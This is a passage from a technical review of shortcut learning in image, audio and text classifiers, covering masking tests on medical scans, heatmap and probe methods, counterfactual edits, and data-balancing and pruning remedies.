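The external test used scans from 116 patients, 58 with pancreatic cancer and 58 without. Nobody had outlined the pancreas in these scans, so only the whole-scan and noise formats were available. Every system scored significantly lower than on its own internal test (P < 0.001). A shortcut based on the scanner would produce this drop, because all 116 patients were scanned on the same General Electric model, and a rule like "General Electric means cancer" can't separate patients with cancer from those without.

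But a model that relied on the pancreas might also have done worse on these patients. Their scans began only about 40 seconds after the contrast injection, and software had synthesised the images from X-rays at two energies. The healthy patients had come for a urinary-tract examination and the cancer patients for a different type of scan, so the external data may have contained a new artefact. Mahmood and colleagues did not investigate why performance fell. The drop alone would be hard to interpret, but the ablation had already shown that the whole-scan system worked without the pancreas.

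The ablation also needed only the development data. External data are scarce, and the US Food and Drug Administration discourages developers from testing repeatedly on the same set, so it makes sense to check whether a system still works without the pancreas before testing it on external data.

### Chest X-rays without the lungs

In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on 93,203 chest X-rays from a single collection, PadChest. They trained separate networks on five versions of the images: the full image, the image without the lungs, the image without a rectangle enclosing the lungs, only the lungs, and only the rectangle. Each network had to recognise five conditions, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart and effusion (a build-up of fluid around the lungs).

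Every version worked when the images were masked the same way in training and testing. The AUC for effusion was between 0.85 and 0.93. For pneumonia, a lung disease, the AUC still reached 0.74 when the rectangle containing the lungs was masked out.

Chance is too low a baseline, because a network may be able to infer a patient's age or sex from the shoulders. Sourget and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier on only birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. It reached 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.72 for effusion, so the networks' performance could come partly from this information. But the networks did better than this classifier on all five conditions.

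Sourget and colleagues also tested the networks trained on full images, changing only the test images. For every condition, these networks did better on images without the lungs than on images showing only the lungs. With the lungs alone, they performed near or below chance on three of the five conditions. When the researchers gradually enlarged the blacked-out area, the largest drop in performance for most conditions came only once it covered most of the image.

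The comparison between "no lungs" and "only lungs" images is weaker evidence against the networks than it looks. An image without lungs keeps most of the original's pixels, and the network's internal representation of it was closer to that of the full image (a cosine similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.76 for the lungs alone, where 1 means pointing in the same direction). The networks may have failed on the lungs-only images partly because those images were more unfamiliar, but that doesn't explain why they succeeded on images without lungs.

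To see whether a doctor could do the same, Sourget and colleagues showed masked X-rays to a radiology resident with five years of experience. The images with the lungs or the rectangle removed contained 35 instances of the conditions, and he found 2. One was an enlarged heart, which is still visible when only the lungs are missing. He was the only reader and didn't know the beam direction, which matters for some diagnoses, but the networks seem unlikely to have relied on signs a radiologist would recognise.

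### A glaucoma test that looked fine

Sourget and colleagues repeated the experiment on Chákṣu, a set of 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. The task was to detect glaucoma. Doctors diagnose it from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and in particular from the size of the "cup" at the disc's centre relative to the whole disc.

| Version of the photograph, in training and testing | AUC |
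|---|---|
| Full image | 0.68 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Disc removed | 0.58 |
| Rectangle around the disc removed | 0.44 |

The network did best with only the disc and was close to chance without it, which is roughly what one would hope to see. A developer who stopped testing here would probably conclude that there was no shortcut.

Sourget and colleagues then enlarged the masks for the glaucoma images alone, or for the healthy images alone, without retraining. If a network ignores the size of the disc, this shouldn't help it much. But for the network trained on discs, the smallest enlargement they tried was enough to push the AUC to 1.0. The network trained without discs also improved as the holes in the glaucoma images grew, up to a point. Both had apparently learned that a larger disc means glaucoma. Disc size alone is not a sign of the disease,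 and it varies between populations, so this rule could misjudge patients from groups that are rare in the training data. (Doctors sometimes make the same mistake.)

It's less clear that the network trained on full photographs had learned this rule. The networks in the size experiment were trained on masked images, where the sharp edge of the disc or hole makes its size very easy to measure. Results on photographs from another glaucoma dataset also suggest a difference, since the disc-only network fell from 0.78 to 0.53 while the full-image network fell only from 0.68 to 0.65.

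The chest X-ray networks did much worse on another public dataset. Those trained on images without the lungs had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.63, which fits the idea that they had learned clues specific to PadChest. Networks trained on the lungs alone also did poorly, with AUCs between 0.53 and 0.60. The full-image networks were significantly better than all the others for three of the five conditions, but they too scored far below their results on PadChest.

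### When the mask gives the answer away

As the glaucoma networks illustrate, the outline of a mask can reveal the label. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) demonstrated that the shape of the removed region can leak the class even if every pixel inside it is blank. This could also happen with the pancreas. The 2018 work on pancreatic cancer used the organ's shape to help detect the disease, so a pancreas-shaped hole may contain some of the same information. In the data of Mahmood and colleagues, the two archives had also supplied their own outlines, and some of those for healthy pancreases missed parts of the organ, so a system could have learned how each archive drew its outlines.

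The chest X-ray networks still scored above 0.7 when Sourget and colleagues removed a whole rectangle, which hides the organ's outline. But the size of the rectangle still depends on the size of the organ. Using the same rectangle for every patient would fix this, though it would remove more of the image. Training a classifier on the blank masks alone would also be worthwhile, since any success could only come from the outline.

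Another approach is to fill the hole with plausible pixels so that the outline is harder to see. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) used this kind of method to limit leakage when checking heatmaps, which mark the pixels that supposedly matter most to a model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that both filling in and retraining tend to favour blurry heatmaps over sharp ones in such checks. This bias is probably less serious when a developer removes a whole organ and doesn't need to rank individual pixels.

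### Signs of disease outside the organ

A model may also succeed without the organ because signs of disease remain elsewhere in the image. Pancreatic tumours often distort the tissue around them, so Mahmood and colleagues removed the entire pancreas, but this leaves the distorted tissue outside it. Effusion collects around the lungs and can remain visible when only the lungs are removed. An AUC above 0.5 without the organ is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut.

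Keeping only the organ in the image doesn't establish whether a model relies on artefacts outside it. In *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025), a network trained on full images had the best average AUC over five abnormalities, 0.794. A separate network of the same design, trained on images with a loose mask around the lungs, did comparably well. These were internal tests, so any advantage of the full image could have come from real signs outside the lungs or from artefacts there.

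A *background-only test* avoids this problem by keeping only a piece of the image that should contain no evidence. Mahmood and colleagues cite earlier work by Shamir, who showed that computers could classify common face-recognition datasets correctly from images without any face, hair or clothing. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) applied the idea to several image collections, using seemingly blank patches of 20 × 20 pixels. On one collection, a network trained on these patches reached about 31% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Because every patch has the same size and shape, its outline cannot reveal the answer. Mahmood and colleagues' noise images serve a similar purpose.

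Results can vary a lot between datasets. *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026) tested networks, without retraining, on patches from eight sets of farming photographs. Average accuracy on WeedCrop fell only from 92.2% on full images to 91.1% on the patches, but it fell much more on other datasets. The patches came from the corners and centre of each photograph and still contained a little of the plant, so some of the accuracy on WeedCrop may be legitimate.

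### Artefacts inside the organ

All of these tests can miss an artefact that lies within the evidence itself. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) blacked out everything in chest X-rays except the heart, lungs and nearby structures, and a network could still identify an image's source dataset 98.96% of the time. If one of those datasets contained mostly sick patients, a model could predict disease from the features that identify the dataset. Removing the lungs would remove those features too, so the model's performance would fall to chance, as it would if the model had learned to recognise the disease.

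Disc size is the same kind of problem, because cutting out the disc also removes the cup-to-disc ratio. Sourget and colleagues exposed it only because they suspected it and changed the size of the mask separately. For an artefact inside the organ, a developer has to alter the suspected feature while leaving the signs of disease in place.

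## How can one show which artefact a trained model relies on?

Heatmaps and patterns in a model's mistakes can suggest which artefact it relies on. A *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, can then show whether the model encodes that artefact. The most direct way to show that the model uses the artefact is to change it in the input and measure how the output changes.

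### Heatmaps and how to sort them

A heatmap displays a score for each pixel. One way to compute the scores, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output back through the network layer by layer, so that the pixel scores add up to the output:

Σ R_p = f(x)

Here f(x) is the model's score for a class such as "horse" in image x, and R_p is the part of that score that comes from pixel p. Other methods use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly.

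The heatmaps in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* exposed the source tag on the horse photographs. Only about a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, and nobody had noticed it in a collection of 9,963 images. But a heatmap explains only one prediction, and inspecting thousands of them is slow. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts heatmaps into groups:

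1. Compute a heatmap for every image of one class.
2. Measure how similar the heatmaps are to one another.
3. Group them by spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvalues of the table of similarities. Large gaps between eigenvalues suggest distinct groups, and so distinct strategies.
4. Plot the groups in two dimensions and have a person look at examples from each.

For the horse class, SpRAy found four strategies. The classifier relied on a horse and rider, on hurdles and other riding equipment, on a source tag in upright pictures, or on a source tag in wide ones.

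SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network that had focused on the horse and rider. That network needed square images, so the developers had padded the edges. In aeroplane images the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand. The network's output changed a lot when they padded the images differently.

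*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapted SpRAy to larger datasets by plotting an intermediate result of the clustering. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* reports failures of SpRAy but also gives a simple example of its intended output. Half the handwritten zeros in a dataset were red, and all the other digits were white. The heatmaps for the zeros formed two clusters, one for colour and one for shape.

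In the horse example, SpRAy put the same tag in two groups depending on the shape of the picture, so it seems to sort heatmaps largely by where the important pixels are. An artefact that moves around the image, or covers all of it, may therefore not form a group of its own.

### Groups of inputs where the model fails

Another way to find an artefact the model may rely on is to look for hidden groups of similar inputs on which it makes systematic errors. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) describes two tools, GEORGE and Domino, that find such groups by clustering the model's internal representations.

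If a search grouped the healthy patients that the tag-only model misclassifies into one cluster, anyone who looked at their images would probably notice the tags. But if the tag matched the disease perfectly, the model would make no mistakes and the search would find nothing. Other problems, such as poor image quality or wrong labels, can also produce a cluster of errors, so a cluster can suggest an artefact to investigate but doesn't prove that the model relies on it.

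### Naming the clue in a sound recording

Someone still has to work out what the images or recordings in a cluster have in common. Domino generates written descriptions, and *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) does something similar for the parts of a recording that matter most to a classifier.

The method divides each recording into segments of a tenth of a second, silences or masks different combinations of them, and estimates which ones affect the classifier's output. It keeps roughly the most important 10% of the segments and silences the rest. Six audio-language models then describe what remains. For each of the six, a text model reads the descriptions of 30 recordings per class and lists up to five concepts that recur in that class but not in the others. A concept counts only if the descriptions from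 at least three of the six models support it.

Bolaños and colleagues tested this on five pairs of sounds that often occur together. For each pair, they trained one classifier on recordings where the target sound came with its companion, and another on recordings without the companion. They judged that a classifier had learned the shortcut if it did significantly worse when the companion was missing. Each score below is the mean of the accuracy on target recordings and the accuracy on non-target recordings, so 0.5 is chance.

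| Target and companion | Score with companion | Score without it | Companion concept found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None |

The method clearly identified three of the four shortcuts the classifiers had learned. It labelled the fourth a "continuous sound", and a person would have to listen to the recordings to discover that this was wind. The method did not falsely flag the clock, and no companion sound appeared among the concepts for the classifiers trained without them.

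This is a good result, although only one of the five pairs tested a classifier that hadn't learned the available shortcut. The method also produced some odd concepts, such as "explosion" for applause and "beep" for what seems to have been music cut off by the silencing. Bolaños and colleagues regard "beep" and "crowd noise" as evidence that the method can discover unexpected shortcuts. That seems premature, because an important segment may contain sounds that the classifier doesn't depend on.

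### Do heatmaps reveal an artefact that nobody suspects?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether such explanations reveal the artefact a model relies on. They planted three artefacts, a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background, in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, which were for estimating bone age, the tag was on every image in the pre-puberty class.

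To check whether a model relied on an artefact, one study added the artefact to images that the model had put in a class other than the one linked with it. The model counted as reliant if more than 85% of these images switched to the linked class. For normal models, the share had to be below 10% for every artefact and class.

They then compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity. Scores of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate similarity, and anything above 0.75 high similarity. The results for the tag on the hand X-rays were:

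| Comparison | Three gradient methods | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|
| Reliant model on tagged images, compared with an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged images, compared with the same ideal | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |
| Reliant and normal models on untagged images, compared with each other | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |

When a model used the tag and the tag was in the image, the heatmaps mostly highlighted it. They also highlighted it, somewhat less strongly, when the model didn't use it, so a developer who sees a highlighted tag can't conclude that the model relies on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

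The last row represents a developer who doesn't suspect the tag and looks only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert this developer. This is clear for Guided Backprop, whose heatmaps are very similar for the two models. The other methods produce different heatmaps for the two models, but a developer normally has only one model and so can't make the comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which also compares models with and without a shortcut, gives a more favourable assessment of some explanation methods.

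Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For classifiers that relied on an artefact, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only predictions and 3 among people who also saw heatmaps. The heatmaps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. Telling people about possible artefacts did not change the heatmap group's median.

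The median fell to 2 only for participants who had been warned and were using TCAV. In this method, the user supplies examples of a concept, such as a tag, and measures how sensitive the model's output is to it. TCAV also gave fewer false alarms than heatmaps in the other tests, but it can't test a concept that nobody has thought of.

These findings are compatible with the discovery of the horse tag, because Lapuschkin and colleagues were looking at images in which the artefact was present and easy to see. They also tested their suspicion by editing the tag, which a developer should do whatever a heatmap shows.

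### What a probe can establish

The linear classifiers that recovered patients' age, sex and race from medical models were probes of the simplest kind. Such a probe can succeed for an uninteresting reason. Suppose a model detects disease perfectly in the 1,000 tagged X-rays and represents nothing else. A probe could still predict the tag with 95% accuracy by guessing "tag" for every diseased patient. Cajas and colleagues therefore look for information that remains once the label is known:

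I(E; A | Y) > 0

E is the model's internal representation, A is the attribute and Y is the label. For the perfect disease detector, this quantity is zero because the representation carries no information about whether a diseased patient has a tag.

Their toolkit implements 20 methods, and they benchmarked the 13 that need only the representations. Twelve of these could be tested on synthetic data with a planted signal. Three raised a false alarm every time on data with no signal, and four never detected the signal, however strong it was. Requiring at least seven of the twelve to agree eliminated the false alarms.

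On chest X-rays from two collections, the probes identified patients' sex easily but missed race, while several other methods flagged it. Cajas and colleagues suggest that the models encode race in a more diffuse, non-linear way that a linear probe can't detect. This is plausible, but their evidence is weak. Five methods did most of the flagging on the X-rays. Three of them always raise false alarms, and a fourth did so on synthetic data once the representations were large enough. Without those three, only 3 or 4 of the remaining 10 methods flagged race in one collection, and 2 in the other. For every model, age and race also produced the same pattern of detections, which suggests that the thresholds were too coarse to distinguish them.

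Even a reliable probe can't show that the model uses a feature. A network's final layer computes a weighted sum of the activations it receives. If one activation records the tag but has a weight of zero, a probe can read the tag perfectly and the tag still has no effect on the diagnosis.

### Changing how strongly a model encodes age

If a model's use of age causes its unequal performance, then making the model encode age more or less strongly should change how unequal that performance is. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) based a test on this idea in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*.

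Researchers trained networks to detect effusion on chest X-rays and gave each network a second output that predicted age. During training, they multiplied the learning signal from the age output by a chosen number. A positive number pushed the shared part of the network to encode more about age, and a negative one pushed it to encode less. They trained five networks for each of 25 values, 125 in total.

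They then measured how well a new classifier could predict age from each network's frozen features. With a network trained only to predict age, the predictions were off by 6.4 years on average, compared with 13.6 years for always guessing the mean age. With the ordinary effusion model, whose training neither encouraged nor discouraged encoding age, the error was 11.9 years. They also measured how much each network's true-positive and false-positive rates varied with patients' age.

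The test looks for a correlation between the two measurements. If networks that encode age more strongly are also more unequal, Brown and colleagues infer a shortcut. Because a larger age error means weaker encoding, a shortcut appears as a negative correlation:

| Training data for effusion | Correlation between age error and inequality |
|---|---|
| Original | −0.224 (p = 0.016) |
| Altered so that patients with effusion were about 11 years older on average | −0.668 (p < 0.001) |
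| Balanced by age | 0.116 (not significant) |

The comparison between the altered and balanced data also shows that a network can encode an attribute without relying on it. Brown and colleagues selected networks trained on each dataset that encoded age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, so a probe would have given the two sets similar scores. But performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patients' age for the networks trained on balanced data, and by 47% for those trained on altered data.

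In another experiment, a skin-disease model was much less sensitive to acne in older patients, but Brown and colleagues concluded that an age shortcut was not the cause. A shortcut had seemed likely because acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the others and the model encoded age strongly. However, changing this encoding had no significant effect on the inequality (correlation −0.177, p = 0.075).

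That conclusion depends heavily on the 5% threshold. The correlation for acne is almost as large as the one for effusion in the original data, which was counted as a shortcut. The extreme cases are more convincing than either.

The test is also narrower than most, because it counts an effect of age as a shortcut only if the effect makes performance more unequal without considerably improving it. This is useful when an attribute may be legitimate evidence, but the test can miss a shortcut that harms every age group equally. It also requires training many new networks, so its results reflect the data and training method more than any one finished model.

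### Editing the artefact

A *counterfactual edit* is a minimal change to one input that adds or removes a suspected artefact and leaves the true label unchanged. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the source tag out of horse pictures, the classifier became much less confident that they showed horses. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, its answer changed from "car" to "horse". By contrast, the deep network's output hardly changed when they removed the tag. Adebayo and colleagues also used counterfactual edits to check which models relied on an artefact.

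The result of an edit is a *paired shift*, the change in the probability that the model gives to the label linked with the artefact:

Δp = p(label | edited input) − p(label | original input)

Suppose a text classifier assigns a probability of 0.92 to a hypothesis contradicting its premise, and removing the word "never" lowers this to 0.80. The paired shift is 0.80 − 0.92 = −0.12, or −12 percentage points. If three other pairs shift by −3, 0 and −17 points, the average of the four is −8 points. A paired t-test checks whether chance could plausibly explain an average this far from zero, given how much the shifts vary. Each example is compared with its own edited version, so differences between easy and hard examples largely cancel out.

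### UNMASK: from a pattern to a paired shift

Removing a negation from a sentence without changing its meaning is harder than removing a tag from a picture, because the sentence has to be rewritten. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated both this rewriting and the search for suspected artefacts. They tested two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on MultiNLI, the dataset of premises and hypotheses.

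GPT-4o read small batches of examples without their labels and proposed superficial patterns, each as a line of code that returns true or false. One pattern checks whether the hypothesis contains any negation from a list. Because each pattern is code, it applies to every example in the same way. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked that the code matched its description. Removing duplicates and faulty code reduced the 625 proposals to 172.

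To check the data, Ravuru and Srivastava screened the patterns by odds ratio on part of it and kept only those that passed again on the held-out 30%. They selected the ten best by a score that combined the odds ratio, how often the pattern occurred and how well it predicted the label.

**Screening the model.** For each pattern, they looked at examples where the pattern was present but its linked label was wrong. A pattern went on to the next stage if the model chose that label more often in these examples than when the pattern was absent, and all ten patterns passed.

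**Editing.** GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the pattern while keeping the label. Code checked that the pattern was gone, and Qwen3-32B judged the label without seeing the original label. If an edit failed, GPT-4o received feedback and tried again. A pattern counted as confirmed if removing it lowered the average probability of its linked label by more than 3 percentage points and the drop was significant at the 1% level.

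Nine of the ten patterns passed on BERT and six on RoBERTa. Five of them illustrate the range:

| Pattern | Linked label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average shift (points) | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis share more than two words | True | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Open | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | False | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
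| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | False | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | False | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

A strong correlation in the data does not reliably show which patterns a model uses. RoBERTa's answers hardly depended on three patterns that affected BERT, although both models were trained on the same data.

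The pattern in the last row has the highest odds ratio but failed the test on both models, which Ravuru and Srivastava take as further evidence that a model doesn't necessarily rely on a correlated pattern. But its average shift was about as large as those of patterns that passed. They calculate that the test, with only 27 pairs, had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it would be safer to call this result inconclusive.

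They also tried film reviews, where the strongest patterns were words like "excellent" and "terrible". Thirteen patterns across two datasets had enough examples to test, and none passed, with average shifts well under one percentage point. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, since such words express what the classifier is meant to detect. The result shows that no single set of words was indispensable, but the part of their explanation that says the model has learned to ignore these words goes too far. An edit that removes "terrible" but keeps the review negative must leave or add other negative wording, and the model can use that instead.

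The method cannot show whether a pattern is spurious. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the pattern with the largest effect was derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them lowered BERT's predicted probability of "toxic" by about 67 percentage points, but most people would consider an insult good evidence of toxicity. Other confirmed patterns were mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation, which are much more likely to be spurious.

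### Using the confirmed patterns to repair the model

Each pattern is code, so it can also sort the training data into groups without hand labelling. Ravuru and Srivastava used these groups with several existing training methods.

On HANS, a test set where word overlap is a misleading clue, the best method raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. BERT lost at most 1.2 points on MultiNLI itself. On CivilComments, retraining only the final layer on equal-sized groups raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier study reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% using human-labelled groups.

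No method worked best on both tasks. Retraining the final layer worked best on CivilComments but did not help on MultiNLI, where it lowered BERT's accuracy by 3.4 points.

It's also unclear how much the edits contributed to the repair. One of the ten CivilComments patterns failed a stricter test on BERT that removed each pattern separately. Leaving that pattern out raised worst-group accuracy by 1.2 points, which is less than the 2 to 3 points by which results varied between training runs. The search for patterns seems to have mattered more. When Ravuru and Srivastava replaced it with a count of words that predict the label and kept the same statistical checks, worst-group accuracy was 68.2% instead of 71.8%. With another training method, however, word counting did better than UNMASK by 3.4 points.

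### What else does an edit change?

An edit can change more than the artefact. To remove the first pattern in the table, GPT-4o had to rewrite a pair until the premise and hypothesis shared at most two words, counting words like "the". This probably makes the connection between the sentences harder for any reader to recognise, so part of the 15-point fall may not be due to a shortcut.

Patterns also overlap. In one example, the premise says that temples in Nepal may take the form of a pagoda, and the hypothesis denies it because "no one" knows the style. A single rewrite of this example removed four patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the shift is therefore an upper limit on what each pattern contributes.

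The same rewrite changed the hypothesis to say that the temples "cannot" use the form. The code counted this as removing the negation because its list of negation words contains "can't" but not "cannot". If BERT treats the two words alike, such edits would make its reliance on negation look smaller than it is.

A more serious problem is that the edit may change the true label. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the label, including 45 of the 50 from MultiNLI. The other five MultiNLI edits were borderline, such as changing "never" to "rarely", which can turn a contradiction into a neutral pair. A good classifier should lower its probability for the original label after such a change. If one edit in ten changed the label and the classifier correctly lowered that probability by 80 points each time, the average shift would be −8 points, about the size of the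 shift for negation, even if the classifier didn't rely on the pattern at all.

RoBERTa's results count against this explanation for three patterns. Both models received the same edits, and RoBERTa is the more accurate model, so if the edits had changed the true label, its output should have changed at least as much as BERT's, but for these patterns it barely changed. The comparison provides no evidence against the explanation for the six patterns that passed on both models.

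Language models leave recognisable artefacts in the hypotheses they write, so a classifier may also react to GPT-4o's style rather than to the missing pattern. One way to check this would be to have GPT-4o paraphrase the same examples while keeping the pattern, and subtract the resulting average shift from the shift measured when the pattern is removed. If removing a negation lowered the probability by 8 points and paraphrasing alone lowered it by 5, only about 3 points could be due to the negation.

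## Can the correlation be removed from the training data?

A developer who knows that tags are correlated with disease in the X-rays can erase the tags, drop or reweight images until the tag no longer predicts disease, or add new images that remove the correlation. All of these methods have drawbacks, usually that they discard data, need more of it, or require detailed knowledge of the artefact.

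### Erasing or covering the artefact

Cropping is the simplest fix. Cutting the same strip off every X-ray removes the tag, along with whatever else was in the strip. *Inpainting* replaces the artefact with invented pixels that match the surroundings. *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Protserov, Repalo and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier uses of both. Lin and colleagues inpainted the text and measuring marks on fetal ultrasound images, which had revealed where the organs were. They also cropped skin photographs at random, because the lesion was always in the middle. Nauta and colleagues painted skin over the colour charts in a skin-cancer dataset, where the charts had appeared only beside benign lesions.

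Inpainting can create a new artefact. If it leaves a visible trace where the tags were, the trace appears on 475 diseased and 25 healthy X-rays, and the odds ratio is still 361. Painting over the same corner of every image avoids this. Erasing the tag also does not remove other differences between the wards, such as a different scanner.

### Tools and lighting in keyhole surgery

Some artefacts can't be erased from images because they are a normal part of the scene. Protserov and colleagues trained a model to mark safe and dangerous places to cut during keyhole gallbladder removal. Of their 2,627 annotated images, taken from 289 videos, 2,473 contained surgical tools. Experienced surgeons mostly keep their tools in the safe zone and point the camera's light at it. A model can therefore learn that tissue near a tool is safe, which is dangerous if a trainee is holding the tool in the wrong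 place.

To break the link, the researchers cut 215 pictures of tools out of the training videos and pasted them into the training images at random positions and angles. They then found 23 short test clips in which the tools moved but the tissue hardly moved, and chose 50 pairs of frames from each. A model that ignores the tools should mark both frames of a pair the same way. The researchers measured agreement with the Dice score, which is twice the area that two markings share, divided by the sum of their areas. A score of 1 means the markings are identical.

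| Pasted into each training image | Agreement, worst clip | Agreement, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.668 | 0.873 |
| One black tool shape | 0.674 | 0.876 |
| Two black tool shapes | 0.652 | 0.879 |
| One real tool | 0.698 | 0.893 |
| Two real tools | 0.765 | 0.908 |
| Three real tools | 0.780 | 0.897 |

Black silhouettes barely helped, so the benefit didn't come from just hiding parts of the image. This makes sense, since a model can easily distinguish a black silhouette from a real tool and keep relying on the real ones.

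To address the lighting correlation, Protserov and colleagues brightened a random spot in each training image. After this training, brightening a spot inside the predicted safe zone caused 1.5% of the pixels marked dangerous to switch to safe, compared with 5% without it. But the test used the same kind of artificial bright spot as the training, so it's unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to a real lamp. The tool result is more convincing because the tools in the test clips really moved.

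The repair was also incomplete. With two pasted tools, agreement did not improve on 4 of the 23 clips according to the paper's results section, or 6 according to its discussion, and the researchers found no clear cause. Nobody had marked the true zones in these frames, so a model's predictions could agree with each other and still be wrong. Accuracy on the ordinary test images stayed about the same, but those images contain the same correlations as the training data. The researchers have not yet tested the model on operations by less experienced surgeons, where the shortcut is probably most dangerous.

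### Balancing the groups

*Subsampling* cuts every group to the size of the smallest, which for the tagged X-rays means discarding 900 of the 1,000 images. *Reweighting* keeps every image but gives each of the 50 exceptions 19 times the weight of any other image (475 ÷ 25), so that all four groups count equally.

Reweighting has a cost too. The 50 exceptions now carry half the total weight, which makes the results depend heavily on a few patients. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of equally weighted images that would estimate an average about as precisely:

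(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,900² / 19,000 = 190

Reweighting also has little effect if the network memorises the exceptions, because their loss is then close to zero even when multiplied by 19.

By 2021, researchers had developed more complex methods. One of these, group DRO, keeps shifting weight during training towards the groups with the highest loss. Another, Just Train Twice, briefly trains one model and then trains a second on data in which the first model's mistakes appear many times. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared these methods with plain balancing on four datasets, including Waterbirds, which consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent:

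| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Reweighting groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling groups | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing was too drastic for MultiNLI. Only about 7% of its sentence pairs contain one of the negation words they studied, so subsampling discards most of the data to remove a correlation that affects only a small part of it.

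They recommended trying subsampling first. It was about seven times faster than group DRO and held up in long training runs, whereas reweighting tended to peak early and then get worse. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives a theoretical explanation, using a linear classifier whose boundary depends on the most extreme examples. A larger group usually contains more of these examples, so it has more influence over the boundary. The paper shows that equalising group sizes can lower the worst-group error when the data have heavy tails.

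Subsampling left only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images. That was probably enough because the network had already been trained on a large collection of everyday photographs. A medical model trained from scratch probably couldn't lose 95% of its data and still perform well.

### Pruning selected examples

It may not be necessary to discard so much. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, tested whether all examples with an artefact do equal harm. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and measured early in training how difficult each image was:

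difficulty = ‖p(x) − y‖₂

Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for image x, and y is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. They then drew a vertical line through 100 images of one class, 0.2% of the training set, and trained a new network. The line had almost no effect when the 100 images were the easiest in their class, but when they were the hardest, the network assigned nearly all test images of another class to the class trained with the line if those images had the line too.

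Adding the word "never" to 100 of the 57,498 contradictions in a version of MultiNLI produced the same pattern in text. Worst-group accuracy was 67.4% without the added word, 55.2% when it was in the easiest examples and 1.0% when it was in the hardest. This is probably because the network can fit the easy examples using the real evidence and needs the artefact only for the hard ones.

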